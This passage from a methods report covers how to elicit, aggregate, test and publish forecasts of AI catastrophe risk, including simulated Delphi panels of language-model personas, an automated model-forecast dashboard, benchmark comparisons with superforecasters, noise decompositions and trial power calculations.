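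An organiser can apply performance weights only to the part of the question that the seeds test. In the mid-2026 survey, the median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 were 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is 2%. Suppose experts who expect faster progress do better on seeds about AI capabilities, and weighting by performance raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%. If the experts' estimates of catastrophe under rapid and slow progress are still weighted equally, those estimates stay at 5% and 1%, and the overall risk becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%.

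## Language models as panellists

SaferAI's cybersecurity study covered nine kinds of attack, but its human experts had time to estimate only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, so the researchers used language models for the other eight. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with five simulated experts in 11 minutes, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

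### How a simulated Delphi works

In Lorenz and Fritz's version, one model plays every part:

1. The organiser writes a briefing sheet and a short description, or persona, for each panellist. The cybersecurity panel had a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each panellist reads the sheet separately and returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
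3. A mediator, also played by the model, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It doesn't name anyone or recommend a number.
4. Each panellist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers.

An organiser can change one line of the briefing and rerun a panel of language models. This isn't possible with human experts because they remember the numbers they have read and given. Lorenz and Fritz used reruns to confirm that ambiguous wording had caused their panels' low ransom estimates.

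Lorenz and Fritz also simulated the 2019 ice-sheet panel, then reran it with observations from after 2018. These showed the ice sheets adding only 0.1 to 0.2 mm more to sea level than the earlier trend predicted, with margins of error several times as large. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, including a fall from 1,178 mm to 941 mm for 2300 under strong warming. Some decrease is reasonable, but a few years of near-trend measurements are weak evidence about 2300, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim the size of the change is right. A rerun measures how far new evidence moves the answers, but someone who understands ice sheets still has to judge whether the change is too large.

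### Estimating a hidden score

When Lorenz and Fritz's panels estimated the hidden success rates of AI hacking agents, their mean estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, and their typical errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Memory of published results alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to state one benchmark's scores from memory. But the panellists answered only once and saw no summary, so the test doesn't measure whether the Delphi rounds help.

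When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. An uninformed panel can easily produce a negative correlation. Suppose three agents solve 10%, 20% and 60% of the tasks, and the panel estimates each agent's rate as the average of the other two. Its estimates are 40%, 35% and 15%, so the best agent gets the lowest estimate.

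Restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark barely helped. The models apparently used information about which AI systems were stronger to place the hidden agent between its neighbours. This works less well when the hidden agent is better than all the others, and the largest error on one benchmark occurred in this case. Questions about future AI risk have the same difficulty, because they concern systems more capable than any with a record.

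### Agreement with human panels

In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' medians were close to the human experts' on probabilities but not on counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 2,000 attempts a year without AI. The total rises to 12,000 using the human medians, about 8,400 using GPT-5.1's and about 158,000 using Opus's. The same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of new victims, appear in both models' written reasons, so those reasons don't explain the gap.

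Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two-hour pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 was on average at least 11.6 points from group B. It therefore agreed closely with only one of the groups, and the comparison can't show which group was right.

SaferAI's simulated experts were five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated experts'.

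An organiser can't fix the models' errors with a standard correction, because even two models from the same company, Anthropic, erred in opposite directions. Compared with the human experts' estimates, Sonnet's quantities were too low and Opus's counts were far too high.

The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than people did, which can distort the average even when the best guess is reasonable. SaferAI fitted many quantities to a distribution whose mean is:

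mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6

Suppose the briefing gives a best guess of $1 million for the damage from an attack without AI, with a range from almost nothing to $20 million. The mean is about $4 million. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $2 million. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen to $1.3 million because the top of the range is much lower. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why their models showed current AI reducing the risk from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had also argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers.

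Some answers were inconsistent as well. The prompt told each simulated expert that the AI could solve every exercise up to a given difficulty, so the estimated risk should never have fallen as that difficulty rose, but sometimes it did. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all the exercises at once. Organisers can check for such contradictions automatically and show the models all the exercises at once too.

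### Personas and base models

Organisers give panellists different personas so that they make different errors. In the first round of the ransomware study, two personas played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points and the gap between models fell to 4.4.

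Each panel ran on one model, so GPT-5.1's panellists never saw the Opus panel's answers and had no reason to move towards them. Personas on the same panel did see one another's answers, and most of their disagreement vanished after one summary. Lorenz and Fritz therefore think that the spread of the first answers and the gap between models indicate uncertainty better than the spread of the final answers does.

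In the simulated pilot, they also replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus, so the specialists' different backgrounds seem to have had little effect on the estimates.

Correlated errors limit averaging here, as they do for one person's repeated guesses. If k equally accurate panellists have errors with a correlation of r, averaging their answers removes as much random error as averaging this many independent ones:

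equivalent independent panellists = k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five personas with a correlation of 0.9 between them are equivalent to 1.09 independent panellists, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.11. Three different models with a correlation of 0.6 would be equivalent to 1.36. These correlations are only illustrative, but they show why adding personas soon stops helping.

Lorenz and Fritz gave their personas different jobs but did not instruct them to disagree. More extreme personas would probably spread the answers out further, since people who answered as a disagreeing friend gave much more varied estimates than people who just guessed again. But if an organiser asks for a panellist convinced that AI will end in disaster, she will get a high estimate because of that instruction, and the panel's average will depend on how many such panellists she includes.

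### Whether models gain from discussion

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) tested discussion among language models on 202 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. Groups of three models first forecast separately. Each model then read the group's forecasts and reasons and answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Some groups received shared background notes, and in others each model received different notes.

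They scored each group's median by log loss, −ln(probability given to what happened), where lower is better:

| Group | Notes | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

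Discussion reduced the mixed groups' loss by about 4%. In the group with the clearest result, that is like raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. Copies of one model gained nothing from discussion and may have become slightly worse.

The evidence for the gain is modest. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If discussion made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 6.6% chance of at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower. The notes didn't detectably improve the forecasts, so the study couldn't test whether discussion helps models pool what they know.

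Using different models may have mattered more than letting them talk. Before any discussion, the mixed groups already had a lower loss than the copies, by 0.042 with different notes and 0.024 with shared ones. These differences are at least as large as the gains from discussion, although the researchers didn't test them. SaferAI found that a second round didn't improve the estimates of its simulated experts either, all of which ran on one model.

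### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard of risk forecasts made entirely by language models. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts, so the dashboard is a poll of models, not a Delphi.

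The models used the institute's usual threshold for a catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares their medians from 10 September with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Four models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the four models must have answered at least 4.5%. Only Opus 5 would have put the risk below the experts' figure.

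The headline figure can therefore jump when the line-up of models changes. If the forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, the median would be 6%. If a new model that forecast 1.5% replaced the one that forecast 7.5%, the median would fall to 3.25%, although no model had changed its forecast. Running the old and new line-ups together for a few weeks would show how much of a change came from the replacement.

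The four models are also less varied than a panel of four people from different backgrounds, because OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other two. They may not be independent of the human panel, because a model that searches the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe can easily find the experts' published numbers.

The dashboard also shows how the forecasts depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that the capability index would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast six months later, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. That factor would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

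### How close models are to superforecasters

The institute bases its case for trusting the dashboard partly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasts on questions whose answers become known. According to Epoch AI, one half of the test uses questions from prediction markets and the other uses questions generated automatically from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

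*Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' company, Good Judgment, objects that the models are being compared with human forecasts collected in 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable as the gap grows, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

A contest with current human forecasters gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing good bots mattered much more than having many of them.

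Models are therefore about level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve soon, but AI catastrophe questions differ from those. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons, whereas the dashboard's forecasts run to 2100. Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought them worse at these than top superforecasters. The dashboard's factor of 1.42 depends on models' conditional forecasts.

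Matching superforecasters is also a low standard on questions about AI itself, because Todd found that their forecasts lagged far behind recent progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months. Models that also underestimate AI progress may underestimate the risk of catastrophe too.

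Forecasting skill can't fix an ill-defined question, and models may make the problem harder to notice. In the ransom example, most of the simulated panellists misread the question in the same way, so their agreement looked like confidence. The dashboard's questions also leave some room for misreadings. Its catastrophe question asks whether AI was the "proximate cause", and forecasters could disagree about whether that includes a war that began with an AI system's false warning. Its questions on cumulative harm count economic damage as equivalent to deaths, so $220 billion of losses can meet the same threshold as 100,000 deaths.

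Because language models answer quickly, organisers can use them to find such problems before recruiting anyone. Organisers could write two versions of the war question, one that counts the false warning as caused by AI and one that doesn't, and run each version several times on several models. If the answers differ threefold between versions but only slightly between repeats, organisers need to settle the definition before human experts see the question. If the answers don't differ, people may still interpret the question in ways that the models' answers didn't reveal.

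## Testing whether a procedure helped and reporting the result

Discussion usually brings a panel's answers closer together, and imagining an opponent spreads them out. Neither change shows that the answers have improved. To find out whether they have, an organiser has to compare them with outcomes, and with those of people who simply answered again without the procedure.

### Spread can be information or noise

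For a set of yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score splits into four parts:

average Brier score = variance of outcomes + bias² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

Bias here is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Forecasts that vary more from question to question make the score worse, unless the variation follows the outcomes closely enough to offset this effect.

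Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference with a fair coin. A researcher tosses it twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The Brier scores follow from the formula:

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Her forecasts | Variance of forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0 | 0.188 |
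| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| The result of an unrelated toss, which she mistakes for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| Nothing about the tosses, and she thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0 | 0.200 |

Suppose a new instruction makes the forecaster who always said 25% start switching between 0% and 50%. Her score improves to 0.125 if her answers reflect the first toss and worsens to 0.25 if they are unrelated to the tosses. Someone who saw only her answers couldn't tell which had happened.

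Forecasters can also come to agree without becoming more accurate on average. If the well-informed forecaster and the misled one talk and settle on 25% every time, the misled one's score improves from 0.25 to 0.188 and the well-informed one's worsens from 0.125 to 0.188, so their average score doesn't change.

### How much of the gain came from less noise

Satopää and colleagues turned these distinctions into a statistical model, usually called BIN. It treats an event as the result of many signals, which add up to a total Z*, and the event happens if the total is positive. The forecaster has her own impression of the total, Z. Then:

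- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Nobody observes Z or Z*, so the researchers estimate the three quantities for a whole group of forecasters from its answers to many questions.

They applied the model to IARPA's 2011–2015 forecasting tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The organisers had randomly assigned people to receive a probability tutorial or not, and to work in teams or alone. Each year they also put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, in their own teams. The last three columns give the improvement from each source as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

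| Change | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

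Less noise accounts for more than 80% of the modelled gain from training, 45% to 60% of the gain from teams, and half of the gain from selection. This surprised the researchers because the tutorial was meant to correct biases such as ignoring base rates. They also estimate that removing all noise would roughly halve a typical group's score, while providing perfect information or removing all bias would each cut it by about a quarter.

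In this model, noise includes overconfidence and can include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe. The superforecasters' row also compares different people, because the organisers chose them for their scores.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models. It found that a model trained on the Brier score improved mostly through better information, while two trained on other scoring rules became noisier and lost part of their gains.

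This kind of diagnosis needs many questions. When Satopää and colleagues simulated data with known answers, the estimates were very uncertain with 10 questions and reasonably accurate with 100. The model also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for AI questions that all depend on the pace of progress. A standing panel could collect enough varied questions over a year or two, which a panel that meets once to discuss catastrophe can't do.

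### A trial for AI questions

A simpler trial can show whether a technique works without explaining why. To test the disagreeing perspective, for example, the organiser randomly assigns people to two groups. Everyone answers each question once, then answers again after the same delay. The control group answers the same questions as before, while the other group answers them as someone who disagrees with them would. The result for each person and question is the squared error of the first answer minus the squared error of the average of the two answers. The technique's advantage is its group's mean result minus the control group's.

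The questions should vary in difficulty and clarity separately. The organiser can do this by writing two versions of each question:

| | Clear | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What share of companies will report using AI in the next round of a named government survey? | What share of companies use AI? |
| Difficult | What share of a newly written set of hacking exercises will the best AI agent solve by 30 June? | What share of hacking will AI be able to do by the summer? |

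Each person sees either the vague or the clear version of a question, and both are scored against the clear version's answer. The difference in error between the versions measures how much clear wording helps, and the organiser can compare this with how much the technique helps. To rank the questions by difficulty, she gives the clear versions to a separate group beforehand and measures how much their answers vary. Answers to the vague versions would also vary because people read the questions differently.

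Even careful writers produce bad questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), professional forecasters checked 149 questions that an automated system had written and rejected 12 outright as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The system also resolved 4 of 100 questions wrongly, including two that it should have annulled. Two people should therefore independently resolve each question in the trial, using a rule written in advance for when to annul a question.

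The questions have to resolve within months, so they can only stand in for questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one suitable source, a survey round that asked the institute's panel about technology companies' valuations and hiring and about data centre construction. A technique that works on these questions may not work on long-run risks. The institute is waiting for questions that resolve in 2030 to learn how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over a longer period.

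#### How many questions and people

The analysis has to let the technique's advantage vary by question, which was the flaw that *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* identified in the first experiments on the disagreeing perspective. That requirement largely determines the size of the trial. Let τ be the standard deviation of the advantage between questions and σ the standard deviation of one person's result. With Q questions, each answered by N people in each arm:

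standard error of the advantage = √(τ²/Q + 2σ²/(Q × N))

For an 80% chance of detecting an advantage at the usual 5% level, the advantage has to be 2.8 times the standard error. In the 2025 experiments, the disagreeing perspective's advantage over plain repetition was between 20 and 50 points of squared error. Assume that τ is 100 points and σ is 500, which a pilot would replace with real figures. The numbers of questions needed are then:

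| People per question in each arm | To detect 30 points | To detect 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 523 | 189 |
| 50 | 175 | 63 |
| 200 | 109 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 88 | 32 |

With only ten questions, the trial would have a 16% chance of detecting a 30-point advantage even with an unlimited number of people. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) make the same point about psychology experiments in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, where recruiting more participants can't make up for having too few test items. They recommend at least 40 people and 40 words per condition for studies of reaction times. In this trial, 40 people per arm and 40 questions would reliably detect only an advantage of about 66 points or more.

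AI experts could not supply all these answers. If each of the Forecasting Research Institute's 339 experts answered 20 questions, they would cover 67 questions with 50 people in each arm. That is enough to detect a difference of 50 points for one type of question, but the design has four types. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about the cost of elicitation and the scarcity of experts. The organiser should therefore start with ordinary forecasters, then repeat the trial with experts, using only the types of question where the technique worked.

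Trials of group discussion need even more participants, because a group of ten produces one result per question. N in the formula then counts groups, so 50 groups per arm means 500 people per arm.

#### A rule for giving up

Organisers who have spent months on a technique will be tempted to find a reason to keep it. They can guard against this by writing down a rule before they see any results. Suppose the organiser decides that an advantage below 30 points isn't worth the experts' time. After the first batch of questions, she calculates a 95% interval for the advantage on each type of question:

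- If the whole interval is below 30, she drops the technique for that type.
- If the whole interval is above zero, she keeps it.
- Otherwise she runs one more batch and drops the technique unless the combined result is clearly above zero.

With 175 questions and 50 people in each arm, an estimated advantage of 5 points has an interval from −16 to 26, so she drops the technique. An estimate of 40 has an interval from 19 to 61, so she keeps it. An estimate of 20 has an interval from −1 to 41, so she runs the second batch. Testing twice at the 5% level raises the chance of keeping a useless technique, so she needs a slightly stricter threshold for each test.

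### Which step for which question

Until someone runs such a trial, organisers have to choose techniques from the evidence that exists:

| Type of question | Use | Skip | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One private answer from each expert, a plain average, and a comparison with the recent trend | Second answers and long discussions | First answers are already close, so a change can easily make them worse |
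| Difficult but clear | A varied panel, ranges, and private answers before and after discussion. For a lone expert, a second answer as someone who disagrees | Agreed group figures, and weights from only a few seed questions | Some errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging cancels them |
| Ill-defined | A rewritten or split question, which everyone answers afresh | Averages, weights, and rewards for matching other people | The answers are about different quantities |
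| Unresolvable | Separate steps, conditional questions, cruxes and consistency checks | Claims of accuracy, and weights from seeds that test something else | No outcome will show in time who was right |
| Near 0% or 100% | Answers as "1 in X", with the median and the average through odds | Imagined opponents, especially with an arithmetic mean | An opponent has room on only one side, so the average drifts towards the middle |

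Some rows have better support than others. The contrast between easy and difficult questions comes mainly from Van de Calseyde and Efendić's experiments with online adults, and nobody has confirmed it with AI experts. The advice on ill-defined questions doesn't depend on experiments.

A question can belong in several rows. "What is the risk of AI doom by 2100?" is ill-defined and unresolvable, and many experts put the risk near 0%. The organiser fixes the wording first, since the other steps depend on it, then follows the advice for the remaining rows. A small pilot helps to identify the question's type. Two clusters of answers suggest two readings, and wide scatter suggests difficulty. Close agreement suggests an easy question, but it can also mean that everyone has misread it, as most of the simulated panellists did with the ransom question.

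An organiser who can't decide between techniques might give each expert a different instruction. In *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, crowds with mixed instructions did no better than crowds in which everyone used the single best instruction. That is a demanding comparison, since an organiser doesn't know beforehand which instruction will be best, but it gives no reason to expect variety itself to improve the estimates.

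### What to publish

Weak estimates can last a long time. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of threat to humanity, and found that researchers often went on citing poorly made ones when sounder ones existed. A reader can tell them apart only if the organiser publishes the following:

- the exact wording of the question, the briefing sheet, and the rulings on borderline cases
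- how many people the organiser invited, how she chose them, and how many left before each round
- every expert's answer in both rounds, under a codename, with the reason for any change
- for quantities, the ranges and confidence levels that experts gave, as well as the rescaled ranges
- for one-off events, the main reasons why the probability could be higher or lower
- the averaging rule she chose beforehand, and the results of the other common rules
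- the date and source that will settle the question, if any will

A summary can still be short. For the earlier example of five experts estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, it might read:

*First answers: 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. After discussion, one expert moved from 10% to 5%, having at first counted disasters that the question excludes. The median stayed at 3%. The mean fell from 8.8% to 7.8%, and the average through odds from 2.6% to 2.3%.*

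A reader can see from this that discussion corrected one misreading but left the disagreement unchanged. Reporting only that "experts put the risk at 8%" would omit both facts. In SaferAI's two-hour pilot, for example, an overall average would have hidden a gap between the groups of up to almost 34 points.

### Whether to give probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates like these when the risk is extinction. Insurers can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and scientists can justify one for asteroid impacts with a physical model fitted to thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable events and no such model for extinction from AI. That leaves a forecaster's track record as the only possible justification, and they doubt that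 any record could show skill at estimating tiny risks.

They support this doubt with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%, so she overestimates every risk smaller than that. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the other forecaster to reliably get the better Brier score. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone could collect on AI disasters, so the doubt is still justified.

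Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an unexplained 10% estimate isn't a reason. They add that such figures mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%.

They still accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and agree that one-off events can have probabilities in principle. Satopää and colleagues defend this last point by arguing that training could not have improved such probabilities if they were meaningless. The evidence that training improved them comes from political questions that resolved within six months, so it doesn't extend to extinction.

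#### A die with hidden faces

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that one number mixes chance with ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about rolling a star have different answers:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One face certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
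- How likely is a star? One of the three visible faces has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- How far is a star still possible? Only two faces rule it out, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

An expert on AI could likewise divide her confidence into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An estimate of 25% can come from an expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, who thinks she knows everything relevant, or from one with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, who thinks she knows almost nothing. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

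The extra answers are useful but hard to combine. If two experts say 15% and 20% and the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method keeps only the cases in which the experts agree and gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68) = 4%. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. Converting them to a probability requires another choice. If you split the die's hidden faces evenly between stars and blanks, the chance of a star is 5/12, or 42%, instead of 1/3.

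#### Judgments that people make anyway

A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its price if:

0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $1 billion, so p > 0.2%

A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no one states that number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such a judgment when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their claim compares two probabilities without stating either, which makes it harder to check.

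The threshold also shows how much precision a decision needs. Of the five experts' first answers (0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%), four are above 0.2%. Those four differ by up to a factor of 30, but all are high enough to justify this rule. If the rule cost $25 billion, the threshold would be 5%. Three experts would then be below it and two above, and an average would hide the disagreement that the government has to settle. A range of probabilities is often more useful than one figure, because an official can see whether the decision changes within it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to prefer policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk.

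The calculation fails for extinction if someone treats the loss as almost infinite, since even a one-in-a-billion chance would then justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. To avoid this, an official can openly set a spending limit and ask experts how much each measure within it would reduce the risk.
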